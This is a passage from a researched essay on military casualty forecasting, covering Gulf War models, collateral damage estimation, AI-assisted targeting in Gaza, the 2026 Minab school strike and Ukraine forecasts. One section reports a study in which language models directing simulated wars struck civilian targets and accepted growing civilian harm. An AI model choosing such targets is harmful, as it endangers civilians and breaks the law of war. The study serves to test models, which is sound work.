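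More accurate troop counts alone would not have corrected the forecasts. Under Lanchester's square law, if 540,000 coalition soldiers fought 210,000 equally effective Iraqis to the end, the coalition would lose about 42,000. To reduce that to 1,000, each coalition soldier would have to be about 41 times as effective as an Iraqi. The Iraqis did not fight to the end, and Epstein gave this as the explanation for the error. "My model is a model of war," Epstein told the Seattle Times. "If war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply." This is only a partial defence, because the model included a number for the losses each side would tolerate before giving ground, so the forecast depended on Epstein's assumptions about Iraqi willingness to fight.

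Mueller, who had studied North Vietnam's tolerance for losses, took a similar view of the Iraqis. In *The Perfect Enemy* (1995), he complained that well-known accounts of the American victory paid almost no attention to Iraqi morale.

Biddle agrees that Iraqi conscripts near the border surrendered in large numbers, but notes that the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, fought back. Iraqi crews in at least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles resisted the main American attack. In 1967, Arab armies with 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli tanks. At that rate, 1,200 Iraqi vehicles would have destroyed about 160 coalition vehicles, but the coalition lost only about 40 armoured vehicles in all.

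Biddle finds that no single advantage explains the coalition's low loss rate. The Marines mostly had 1960s tanks without the army's thermal sights or advanced armour, yet they lost fewer tanks than the army. The attackers did not outnumber the defenders in several important battles. Israel had also faced much less skilled opponents in 1967, yet its loss rate was more than ten times the coalition's. A statistical model, even a modern AI one, trained on earlier tank wars would therefore probably also have forecast far too many deaths.

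### Fighting 73 Easting again

Biddle's own explanation is that new technology made Iraqi mistakes much more damaging than they would have been in earlier wars. His main evidence is one battle. On 26 February 1991, in a sandstorm, three American cavalry troops (units of 20 to 30 armoured vehicles) ran into a Republican Guard brigade near a map line called 73 Easting and destroyed it, along with the units that counterattacked. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles, while their fire destroyed one American vehicle and killed one soldier.

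The Iraqis made two notable mistakes. First, crews had parked their tanks behind piles of sand instead of digging them in. The piles were easy to see on the flat desert and did not stop American shells. Thermal sights also let the Americans see and shoot through the storm from much farther away than the Iraqis could see. Second, the Iraqi outposts failed to warn the main force. After weeks of bombing, many crews were staying out of their tanks, and when the first shells landed, some mistook them for another air raid and ran for shelter.

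Researchers had reconstructed the battle vehicle by vehicle, so they could rerun it in an army simulation called Janus and change selected conditions.

| Iraqi tank positions | Warning of the attack | US thermal sights | US air supremacy | US vehicles lost, of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind sand | No | Yes | Yes | 2 (as in the real battle) |
| Behind sand | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 2 |
| Dug in | No | Yes | Yes | 5 |
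| Dug in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost 50 |
| Behind sand | Yes | No | Yes | 39 |
| Behind sand | No | No | Yes | 16 |
| Behind sand | No | No | No | 40 |

In the first four rows, the Americans had all their technology. Warning the Iraqis made almost no difference by itself, and digging in their tanks alone raised American losses by three vehicles. Correcting both mistakes raised American losses to almost 50, whereas adding or multiplying the separate effects would predict about 5. The Americans could exploit either mistake, so the defence became dangerous only when the Iraqis made neither. American skill mattered too. In another run the Iraqis made both mistakes, but the American units arrived strung out instead of together and lost more than 25 vehicles.

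The simulation probably exaggerates what those two corrections would have done for the real Iraqi army. Biddle acknowledges that the simulated Iraqis otherwise had American standards of gunnery and maintenance, so the run with almost 50 losses describes a far better army than Iraq's. American losses were lower in the U.S. Army's runs, where the tanks were not hidden as deeply. Janus came close to the real result when it used the real conditions, but no battle has tested its results under the changed conditions.

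Several scholars disagreed with Biddle. The political scientist Daryl Press argued that skill or technology alone would have been enough. At the Burqan oil field, Marines with older equipment beat an Iraqi attack without loss, and at Wadi al Batin, Press argued, Iraqi shells could not penetrate the newest American tanks even at short range. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle (1997) replied that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which usually brings fewer losses than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored no more than about 11 hits but still knocked out four of the American tanks, so the armour was not impenetrable. Biddle's argument is stronger on these two battles, but two battles are little evidence, and neither side could test its claim by rerunning the war. Another critic, Thomas Keaney, gave more weight to air power,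 and Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts gave more to the coalition's better knowledge of where both sides' forces were.

If Biddle is roughly right, American losses in 1991 depended heavily on whether the Iraqis made basic mistakes, which forecasters could not know for certain. A useful forecast might have given a 60% chance that the Iraqis would defend badly, with a few hundred American deaths, and a 40% chance that they would defend well, with several thousand. Commanders could then have asked their intelligence officers which was more likely, for instance by checking whether Iraqi crews were digging in their tanks.

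### The base of sand

Some of the Pentagon's own modelers had warned before the war that its models were unreliable. In March 1990 Paul Davis of RAND and Donald Blumenthal, a consultant to the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, circulated a critique that they updated during the air campaign. In *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991), they argued that the Defense Department was spending heavily on computers and graphics but very little on finding out whether its combat models were true.

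They also wrote that the military might require a new model to give the same answers as the old one, only faster, or to agree with the impressions of the most senior officer concerned. Many models calculated losses in great detail but included tactics, strategy and command only implicitly, through their input data, although history suggests that these factors matter most. When NATO asked in 1989 how few divisions could still defend its front, analysts gave estimates from 15 to 45 and at first did not mention how uncertain these estimates were. In November 1990, as the United States considered attacking in Kuwait, most models in use still simulated American forces on the defensive.

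Analysts had made these complaints before. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) quotes a 1975 RAND study that proposed moving talent from building models to collecting evidence. In 1980 GAO, which audits the government for Congress, called the scientific understanding of conventional war "relatively primitive".

Davis and Blumenthal wanted officials to keep using models, but to explore possibilities rather than as "answer machines". They also wanted a new office to support research on combat. They preferred the term "evaluating" to "validating", because validating a model suggests more certainty than anyone can have about war. They noted that models are sometimes better at describing a battle afterwards than at predicting it, because analysts may not know important inputs, such as how well each side will fight, until the battle is over.

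### The 3:1 rule

The rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win is much simpler than any of these models. In the journal *International Security* in the late 1980s, Mearsheimer defended it as a rough guide to breakthrough battles on one part of a front, while Epstein denied that the historical evidence supported it.

In some Gulf War battles, the winning side did not outnumber the enemy. At 73 Easting a smaller force attacked a larger one and destroyed it. At Medina Ridge an American brigade attacked a Republican Guard brigade of about the same size and destroyed its armour in 40 minutes without any American casualties. Davis and Blumenthal write that across past battles the ratio of force sizes bears no relationship to the outcome. They add that officers had learned the opposite from war games, because the games understated the effects of surprise and manoeuvre.

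The 3:1 rule is much harder to refute if strength includes troop quality, because an analyst can always decide afterwards that the winner was three times as strong. The Dupuy Institute rejects the rule and prefers Dupuy's ratio of combat power. But that ratio helps a forecaster only if someone can estimate troop quality before the battle.

The 3:1 rule has remained in use anyway. According to The Dupuy Institute, the developers of a combat model for Joint Staff training reported in 2017 that they had checked the plausibility of its results against four cases. Three were real operations, including 73 Easting, and the fourth was the 3:1 rule. A model that passes the fourth check matches a popular belief about war that may be wrong.

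### Testing a model against past battles

The Dupuy Institute has responded to the base of sand problem by collecting more data on past battles. Its main database covers 752 division-level engagements from the twentieth century, and others cover battalions and companies. The institute has used these databases to test the successor to Dupuy's original model, and says that hardly anyone else has tested a combat model against history this way. One exception is an army model that analysts checked against the Ardennes campaign.

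In one of these tests, described by The Dupuy Institute, analysts ran the model twice on each battle. They first assumed that both sides' troops were equally good, then used the result to infer the difference in quality and ran the model again with that difference. Only the first run resembles a forecast, because the second uses information from the battle it is supposed to predict. A good result in the second run shows that the model can fit a battle once somebody knows how well the troops fought. A fairer test would estimate each army's quality from some battles and use that estimate to predict others.

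Taylor makes a different point in Dupuy's favour, that several Pentagon models borrowed casualty curves from historical work like Dupuy's but calculated force ratios with a different system of weapon scores. Because the curves were not made for those scores, the models' casualty estimates were wrong even if the curves and ratios were each sound.

The Dupuy Institute used a different method for a later war. In January 2005 it compared Iraq's insurgency with 28 earlier ones and forecast that the war would last around ten years and might kill 5,000 to 10,000 Americans. When American troops left in December 2011, after almost nine years, 4,485 had died. The forecast was slightly high but far closer than those of 1990. Because it came from comparing insurgencies, it is weak evidence of the combat model's accuracy. In an undated article, the institute writes that the US Army still has no approved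 tool or formal method for estimating casualties.

### What the forecasts changed

The early forecasts probably helped change the plan. According to the Dupuy Institute, concern about casualties was one reason President George H. W. Bush's administration dropped the frontal attack with a single army corps and approved Schwarzkopf's flanking attack with two. If so, the September forecast was useful because it led commanders to choose a safer plan, even though its number never came true.

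Casualty forecasts also entered the debate over whether to fight. In the Senate on 10 January 1991, Edward Kennedy argued against war by pointing to the 45,000 body bags that the Pentagon had sent to the region. Two days later the Senate authorized the war by 52 votes to 47. With a margin that small, higher forecasts might have prevented the war, but party loyalty and hopes for economic sanctions also divided the senators. Mueller, who had preferred sanctions, told the Seattle Times afterwards that the war had been too likely to turn "quite ugly" to be worth the risk, a judgment that one good outcome doesn't refute.

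Based on its casualty estimates, the army prepared 10,000 hospital beds, calling up all or part of 24 reserve hospitals. Anderson lists this among the harms of forecasting too high, along with $111 million in army contracts and $212 million in navy fuel contracts that the services cancelled after the war. The contracts are weak evidence of waste, because cancelling them saved money and the war's short length was also a reason to cancel. But the hospitals tied up people and transport that the army could have used elsewhere.

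Some of this excess was reasonable. Suppose that lacking a bed for a wounded soldier is 20 times as bad as having one bed too many. A medical planner would then add beds until the chance of needing the last one fell below 1 in 21, or about 5%. This means preparing for many more casualties than the most likely number, and most of the beds should stand empty in most wars. It is a mistake to treat the planner's figure as the expected number of casualties when debating whether to go to war. Forecasters can avoid this by giving the whole range with probabilities, so that medical planners can use the high end and senators can see how likely it is.

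Overestimating casualties also affected later wars. Biddle writes that after 1991 the Pentagon used the Gulf War as its standard for acceptable casualties and tested new weapons in simulations of updated versions of it. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Brookings' *Counting Casualties* observed that many Americans who would support a war with 250 deaths might feel differently about one with ten times as many. The low losses of 1991 made a victory with few casualties easier to imagine, but Biddle's simulations suggest that the same American force could have lost far more soldiers against an enemy that made fewer mistakes.

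## Estimating civilian deaths before an air strike

Before a planned air strike, American officers forecast how many civilians a particular bomb or missile will kill or injure. The forecast helps determine how senior the person who approves the strike must be. If the cutoff is ten, a general in the field might be able to approve a strike with a forecast of nine, but one with a forecast of eleven might need approval from Washington.

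### From a target to a number

The military has a standard method for estimating collateral damage, its term for unintended harm to civilians and their property. The estimate is one part of a longer targeting process. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), officers set objectives, develop targets, match weapons to them, decide, strike and then assess the results.

The estimation method, formerly set out in Joint Chiefs of Staff Instruction 3160.01, has five levels. Analysts stop at the first level where they judge the risk to civilians to be low.

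1. They confirm that the target is a military one, check it against a list of places that forces must not strike, and look for civilian buildings within reach of the blast and fragments.
2. They repeat the check for broad classes of weapon, allowing for the target's size and for how far each class tends to miss.
3. They choose a specific weapon and fuse. A bomb that explodes below ground, for example, throws fewer fragments into the street.
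4. They refine the estimate by considering how well nearby buildings would withstand the blast.
5. If civilian buildings are still at risk, they estimate the casualties.

In simplified form, the last step is a multiplication for each building:

expected casualties = floor area at risk × people per square metre × share of those people harmed

The number of people per square metre comes from population tables, which list typical densities for each kind of building by day and night. Suppose a strike would affect 1,000 square metres of an apartment block and harm a quarter of the people there, and that the cutoff for needing a higher official's approval is ten casualties.

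| Situation | Floor area per person | People present | Expected casualties | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, many residents at work | 50 m² | 20 | 5 | Field commander |
| Night, residents at home | 20 m² | 50 | 12.5 | Higher official |
| Night, relatives sheltering with residents | 10 m² | 100 | 25 | Higher official |

The three rows differ only in the number of people present; the blast is the same. A commander can use the table to save lives by striking during the day. But population tables show where people usually are, and people in a city under attack may flee their homes or crowd into a few solid buildings. If the analyst uses the ordinary night figure while families are sheltering in the block, the estimate will be half what it should be.

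The method also does not account for passing pedestrians or cars, bombs that malfunction, or explosives stored in the target that the strike sets off. Most importantly, it assumes that the analysts have identified the target correctly.

### What a cutoff controls

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed approval from Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld for strikes they expected to kill more civilians than a set limit, which the military calls the non-combatant casualty cutoff value. Human Rights Watch later criticized the strikes on Iraqi leaders in that war. American forces had located some of these leaders by their satellite phones, which could not show which house in a neighbourhood a person was in, so even a careful estimate of the damage around one house was of little use if the target might be in another.

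The cutoff determines who approves a strike, not whether it is lawful. A strike expected to kill three civilians can be unlawful if the target is trivial, and a senior official may lawfully approve a strike above the cutoff if the target is important enough.

A small difference can matter a lot near a cutoff, as it did when rounding changed how often American aircraft bombed a Vietnamese hamlet. Unlike the advisers who reported on those hamlets, an analyst who estimates eleven deaths knows that an estimate of nine would avoid a delay. The analyst can lower the estimate honestly, by recommending a smaller bomb, or dishonestly, by assuming that fewer people are at home. An auditor who found many estimates just below the cutoff would have to compare them with later counts of the dead to tell which had happened.

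A cutoff based on expected deaths also doesn't account for the risk of rare disasters. A strike that is certain to kill five civilians and a strike with a 1% chance of killing 500 both have an expected toll of five. A cutoff for each strike doesn't limit total deaths either. If commanders carry out 1,000 strikes with an expected toll of five each, they should expect to kill 5,000 civilians, possibly without a senior official approving any of the strikes. The lack of a limit on total deaths matters more when AI helps a staff find targets faster.

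### Who was in the building?

In 2021 the New York Times published more than 1,300 of the American military's assessments of reported civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. Its reporter Azmat Khan had obtained them through information requests and lawsuits, and had visited many of the bombed sites. Readers can use the files to compare what officers expected with what happened.

A casualty estimate can fail because the weapon does more damage than analysts predicted, or because the analysts are wrong about who is at the target. Many of the worst cases in Khan's reporting were of the second kind. In July 2016 American special operations forces bombed what they thought were Islamic State staging areas near Tokhar, in northern Syria, and reported killing 85 fighters. Khan found that they had hit houses where villagers were sheltering for the night and killed more than 120 of them. At the sites Khan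 visited, misidentification was much more common than the military's assessments suggested.

A March 2017 strike on a building in Mosul involved both kinds of error. American forces dropped one bomb to kill two snipers on the roof, and the building collapsed, killing more than 100 civilians. The military's investigators concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State had placed inside, though some residents disputed this. The officers who planned the strike also didn't know that families were sheltering below.

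Better weapons data can correct the estimated share of people harmed, but not a mistake about the target. If analysts believe that a building is empty, they multiply that share by zero and get zero, however accurate the share is. They would have to include the chance that they are wrong about the target. Suppose they misidentify one target in 500, and each mistake kills 100 civilians. This adds 0.2 expected deaths to every strike, which is too few to push many strikes over a casualty cutoff, but it adds up to 200 expected deaths across 1,000 strikes.

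Khan's files can't show how often the estimates were wrong, because the military wrote these assessments only after somebody reported civilian deaths. The files leave out strikes that killed nobody and strikes whose victims nobody reported. An investigator who wants to measure the error rate has to visit strike sites whether or not anyone reported deaths there. Khan and Anand Gopal had done this for the New York Times Magazine in 2017, at nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq. They found that about one strike in five had killed civilians, a far higher rate than the American-led coalition had acknowledged.

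In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, said the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He said that without such checks, a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Khan is still dissatisfied with the official checks, and in a Responsible Statecraft interview, *The US kill count in Iran makes the phrase ‘precision strikes’ absurd* (2026), accused the Pentagon of continuing to obscure the truth about civilian deaths.

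### Lavender and the limits set in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Israel's air campaign in Gaza in +972 Magazine and Local Call. Its sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, described Lavender, an AI system that rated how likely each person in Gaza was to be a militant. Early in the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. In an internal check of a sample, it had been right about 90% of the time.

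According to these officers, the army set limits in advance on how many civilians a strike could kill. The limit was 15 or 20 for a junior militant during the first weeks of the war, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. Such a short review makes it hard to resist automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong.

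The Israeli military denied much of this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources. It also said analysts examine each target independently, and officers weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected civilian harm. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers strike a wider range of targets and risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The military acknowledged changing its rules after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, but said it had followed the law. The preset limits are therefore better supported than the claims about how officers used Lavender's ratings, because the evidence for those claims comes mainly from the six officers' accounts.

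If the 90% figure is right, a limit of 20 civilians per target allows about 22 civilian deaths for each militant killed. Ten strikes at the limit would kill nine militants, 200 bystanders and one man whom the system had wrongly marked as a militant, for a total of 201 civilians.

Abraham's sources also said the army estimated the number of people in a house by taking the number who had lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house with ten residents counted as having five. This could be accurate on average but wrong for nearly every house, because families tend to leave or stay as a group, so a house with ten residents would hold either ten people or none.

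The error would also be worse in the houses the army bombed, because the formula averages over empty and full houses and the army would be choosing the full ones. The officers said another system alerted them when a suspect had come home. A suspect who comes home at night probably has a family that has stayed, so the house is more likely to hold ten people than none.

### Language models that choose targets

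A language model that recommends strikes may have no written limit on civilian deaths, but researchers can still infer from its choices how many it accepts. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 direct countries in simulated conflicts. It ran 90 crisis simulations across three regions of the world and counted how often the models chose civilian targets. It also measured how much civilian harm they would tolerate, using a simulated version of the casualty value in military doctrine.

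All three models attacked civilian targets, which the law of war forbids, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, almost four times Gemini's 0.90. LLaMA's choices had an average casualty value of 28.4, compared with 17.6 for Gemini's. Gemini's average would have been below a commander's cutoff of 20, and LLaMA's above it. Across the models, the average value rose from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 in later turns.

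Drinkall concludes that choosing a model also means choosing how much legal and moral risk is acceptable. The buyer may not realize this, because a figure such as 28.4 does not appear in the contract. The figures should not be applied to real operations, because the models are now old and had no special preparation for military use, and Drinkall does not claim that they predict how a military version would behave. The rise in later turns is also ambiguous, since a human commander might accept more harm as a war escalated.

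A model that answers questions about the law of war correctly may still break that law. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American military law and ethics. GPT-4o tied for the best average score, 95.4%, yet it was one of the models that chose civilian targets in Drinkall's simulations. One question describes an attack that offers a significant military advantage but will probably kill or injure 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions, so a model can choose it without judging whether harming 15 civilians is excessive.

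### What proportionality requires

The proportionality rule in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts a rule of proportionality as binding. The rule applies only to attacks on military targets. Attacking civilians deliberately is unlawful whatever the advantage.

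The proportionality test compares two forecasts, the expected civilian harm and the expected military advantage. International judges have asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. A death toll far higher than anyone could have foreseen therefore doesn't necessarily make a strike disproportionate, and a reckless strike may have been disproportionate even if it happened to kill nobody. This standard makes good forecasts valuable. If a well-tested model gives a 30% chance that a school is in session next door, a commander can hardly claim later that nobody could have expected children to be there.

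Suppose a strike has a 70% chance of killing an enemy commander and will kill six civilians on average, whether or not it succeeds. That is about 8.6 civilian deaths for each commander killed. If the chance of success is really 10%, the figure rises to 60. An overconfident forecast of success can therefore make a strike look proportionate just as easily as an underestimate of civilian deaths can.

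But even perfect forecasts do not show whether 8.6 deaths are excessive. That depends on the military value of killing the enemy commander, and the law gives no formula for weighing military advantage against civilian lives. A developer could estimate one from strikes that officers approved in the past. The model would then repeat those officers' value judgments, including any that were wrong, and someone would still have to decide that those judgments were good enough to copy.

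The law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Attackers rely on intelligence analysis to decide whether a target is military, judge proportionality and choose precautions (Voss, 2025), so one wrong database entry can lead to errors in all three.

### A test for responsibility laundering

Under the legal doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they fail to prevent or punish them. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a military commander meets the knowledge requirement if he should have known about the crimes. According to Just Security, he must have known of a violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but the statute reserves the "consciously disregarded" standard for civilian superiors. The greater obstacle to holding a commander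 responsible is that a subordinate must have committed a crime. If every officer sincerely trusted a bad forecast, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for.

A person can still be blamed for something they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the people who built it. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve a target could easily end up in this position.

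In agency laundering, as Rubel, Castro and Pham define it, the people with real power hide their own part in the decision. The two can happen together, with a general saying that the system chose the target and an inquiry then punishing the officer who clicked "approve". Four questions help to detect laundering in a particular strike:

- Who set the limit? Somebody chose how many deaths to accept and how certain the intelligence had to be, even if software later applied those choices thousands of times.
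- Who could refuse? A reviewer needs the authority, the time and enough independent information to reject a recommendation.
- What record did they keep? It should include the original forecast, its sources, any warnings and the reasons for going ahead.
- Who had to answer for the result? This means a named person whom someone outside the chain of command can question and, if necessary, punish.

A commander can rely heavily on a forecast without obscuring who is responsible if these questions have clear answers. If officials say that "the system" set the limit or that "the process" failed, they are probably hiding somebody's decision. If the accounts from Gaza are accurate, senior officers set the limits, and a written order makes those officers easier to identify. But a reviewer with 20 seconds had little power to refuse.

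The Gaza order also supports the view that written estimates can make responsibility easier to trace, contrary to the worry that they launder it. An officer who signs a form predicting 12 civilian deaths has admitted to expecting them, while a decision to bomb a house on instinct leaves little to examine. Khan could compare expectations with results only because the military had written so much down. This is a good argument for keeping estimates, but Khan had to sue to get the files, and a record does little to hold an organisation to account if only that organisation can read it.

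### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during morning lessons. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, according to KEYT, an American news station. Just Security reports that three missiles hit the compound, and that the second hit a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first.

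The school building had once been part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, cites satellite images that show a wall being built between the school and the base in 2016. The school also had a website with photographs of its pupils. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command, which was running the war, reportedly used that listing to prepare the strike.

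This error concerned who was there, not the effects of the blast. The military has not published its casualty estimate for the strike. If planners thought the building was an ordinary part of a naval base, they may have expected few or no civilian deaths, in which case a casualty cutoff would not have required them to refer the decision to anyone more senior. Just Security observes that such an estimate could appear to satisfy proportionality even though it was based on a false premise.

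Averages would not have revealed the danger either. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If no other strike had killed civilians, the 156 deaths at the school would average about 0.16 per target. A system that predicted zero deaths for every strike would then have been right more than 99.9% of the time, but would have failed to predict the deaths at the school.

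#### What part did AI play?

The Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources, throughout the campaign. Senior officials said it helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Its role in this strike is less clear. The headline of Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* states the view of its sources. According to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, an internal American report also attributed the mistake to human error rather than the technology. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

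The reported details mostly support the view that people made the crucial mistakes. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development software contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Officials ignored the alerts for "expediency". The Decoder, a technology news outlet, reports that the military missed a note identifying the target as a school. It adds that some targeting experts want more automation, because software could compare targets with public maps and flag mismatches for a person to review.

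Even if people were at fault, the system they worked in may also have contributed. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI, whether or not it created the faulty intelligence, moved it into operational decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it. Just Security raises the possibility that Maven or a similar tool "laundered" the old listing into the strike plan by making it look like fresh analysis. That would be a serious flaw, but no published finding shows this happened.

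#### Applying the four questions

The most important limit at Minab was how old intelligence could be before someone had to recheck it. Alerts existed, so somebody had set such a limit, and the CNN report suggests that senior officials let others exceed it. The public does not know these officials' names. An inquiry that looked only for the officer who entered the coordinates would miss their decision.

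Targeting officers, military lawyers and the approving commander had the authority to refuse the strike and shared the duty to verify the target. But a lawyer who saw only the old listing would have had no reason to object, and Semafor makes a similar point about reviewers who did not compare current satellite photographs with older ones. Two Israeli officials told the Washington Post (2026) that nobody had cross-checked the target with Israel's military. The pace of the campaign probably made refusal harder, since a thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, although planners had time to review many of them before the war.

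The military seems to have kept a fairly good record. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to KEYT. In May, the command's chief said the full investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). An official blamed the later delay on failures that went back years and involved several layers. Members of Congress pressed for the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon had released nothing by 26 November.

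Maven reportedly used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that he did not know whether Claude had played any role in the strike.

Nobody has yet been publicly held accountable for the strike. President Trump first blamed Iran, but Iran has no Tomahawk missiles, the type that apparently hit the school. The military's inquiry had some independence because a general from outside the chain of command led it, but Kumar notes that the Pentagon disciplined only a few people after similar past strikes. Lawyers disagree about whether the strike was a crime. Just Security argues that a mistake caused by old data falls well short of the intent that the Rome Statute requires. Kumar replies that international tribunals have accepted recklessness as enough, and that failing to update the data could qualify.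 In April, more than 100 American experts in international law likewise said that the strike could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

Just Security considers a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic, because it requires only that someone negligently failed to do a job. That could bring some accountability, but it could also create a moral crumple zone, because the charge applies only to people in uniform. It would most easily reach an analyst or officer who failed to update a file, and could not reach a civilian official who had weakened the checks on that person's work. Kumar cites a ProPublica investigation that found the Pentagon under Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had dismantled 90% of its teams for reducing civilian harm. It is not known whether those teams would have caught the error, and a published investigation should try to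 find out.

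## Forecasts of the war in Ukraine

In early 2022 American intelligence agencies knew where Russia had massed its troops around Ukraine, and they correctly warned that it would invade. But officials expected a quick Russian victory, which never came. In 2023 American, British and Ukrainian officers used war games to plan an offensive, and Ukraine's top commander abandoned the plan on the fourth day of the offensive. Since late 2024 Ukraine has collected video of Russian losses that is far more detailed than the data MACV had in Vietnam, but it still has to guess how Russia will respond to them.

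### Kyiv in three days

General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed members of Congress behind closed doors on 2 and 3 February 2022. He told them that a full-scale Russian invasion could take Kyiv within 72 hours and kill 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian soldiers, according to congressional sources cited in Fox News' *Gen. Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours*. Russia invaded on 24 February and never took the city. Fox News reported that by early April Milley was telling Congress the war could last years.

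Like McNamara's "likely" in 1965, "could fall" is too vague to score. At a U.S. Senate hearing in May 2022, Senator Angus King recalled firmer testimony that Kyiv "was going to fall in 3 or 4 days" and that the war would last two weeks (*Senate Hearing 117-960*). He may have been thinking of other witnesses, but a written probability would have made clear what the witnesses had forecast.

Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, agreed at the hearing that the forecast had been "grossly wrong", but argued that the agencies had far more successes than failures across the whole operation. If an analyst had given a 90% chance to both the invasion and the fall of Kyiv within two weeks, the first forecast would have a Brier score of 0.01 and the second 0.81. Their average, 0.41, is worse than the 0.25 the analyst would have got by answering 50% to both.

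The second forecast also mattered for the decision whether to arm Ukraine. In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a review for the Washington think tank CSIS, Cohen and O'Brien (2024) argue that pessimism about Ukraine's chances held back military aid before the invasion and the supply of advanced weapons after it. King likewise thought that a better forecast would have led the United States to help sooner. A forecast of collapse can therefore make a collapse more likely, because an army with fewer weapons is easier to defeat. This forecast was wrong despite that effect.

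### What the estimates rested on

Cohen and O'Brien collected 181 published analyses and found that specialists on the Russian military agreed remarkably closely. Cohen and O'Brien had no access to classified estimates, but they inferred from officials' testimony that the intelligence agencies made errors similar to the specialists'.

In a foreword to the review, the historian Hew Strachan traces part of the problem to the *Military Balance*, an annual reference book that counts each country's troops and equipment. Russia had about 900,000 active troops and Ukraine 209,000, a ratio of more than four to one, which satisfied the 3:1 rule. But at the end of 2021 the Financial Times put the Russian force on the border at 175,000, fewer than Ukraine's active troops. An attacker can still outnumber the defender at the places it chooses, and Ukraine could not send every soldier to the front. Even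 so, analysts had reason to doubt that 175,000 troops could quickly overrun a country of Ukraine's size, even without judging either side's morale.

Many analysts also expected Russia to fight as the United States would have. They forecast an opening air campaign of "shock and awe", a phrase associated with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Cohen and O'Brien quote The Economist's judgment in January 2022 that the Russians might reach Kyiv as easily as the Americans had reached Baghdad.

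Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014, and the British, Canadian and American officers who had been training its soldiers had better information about them than most analysts did. According to Strachan, Britain treated its trainers' reports as a matter of defence relations and did not pass them to the people assessing Ukraine's strength. Two retired American generals, Ben Hodges and Mark Hertling, were considerably more optimistic about Ukraine's chances than most analysts. Their success is weak evidence that generals forecast better than specialists, since it is easy to find someone who was right once the result is known. There is a stronger case for asking the trainers, because they had watched the Ukrainians at work.

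### Will to fight as a forecasting problem

King thought the agencies had missed the Ukrainians' will to fight. Berrier replied that analysts had not said in any assessment that the Ukrainians lacked it, but had doubted their capacity, given the size of the Russian force. King pointed out that analysts had not said the Ukrainians had the will either, and Berrier conceded that it had since been "everything".

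Berrier's distinction is useful, but it doesn't excuse the forecast, because anyone who forecasts a battle from capacity alone is assuming some level of will without stating it. Suppose Kyiv has a 95% chance of falling within two weeks if Ukraine's government and army lose the will to fight, and a 25% chance if they keep it.

| Chance that Ukraine loses the will to fight | Chance that Kyiv falls within two weeks |
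|---|---|
| 90% | 88% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 32% |

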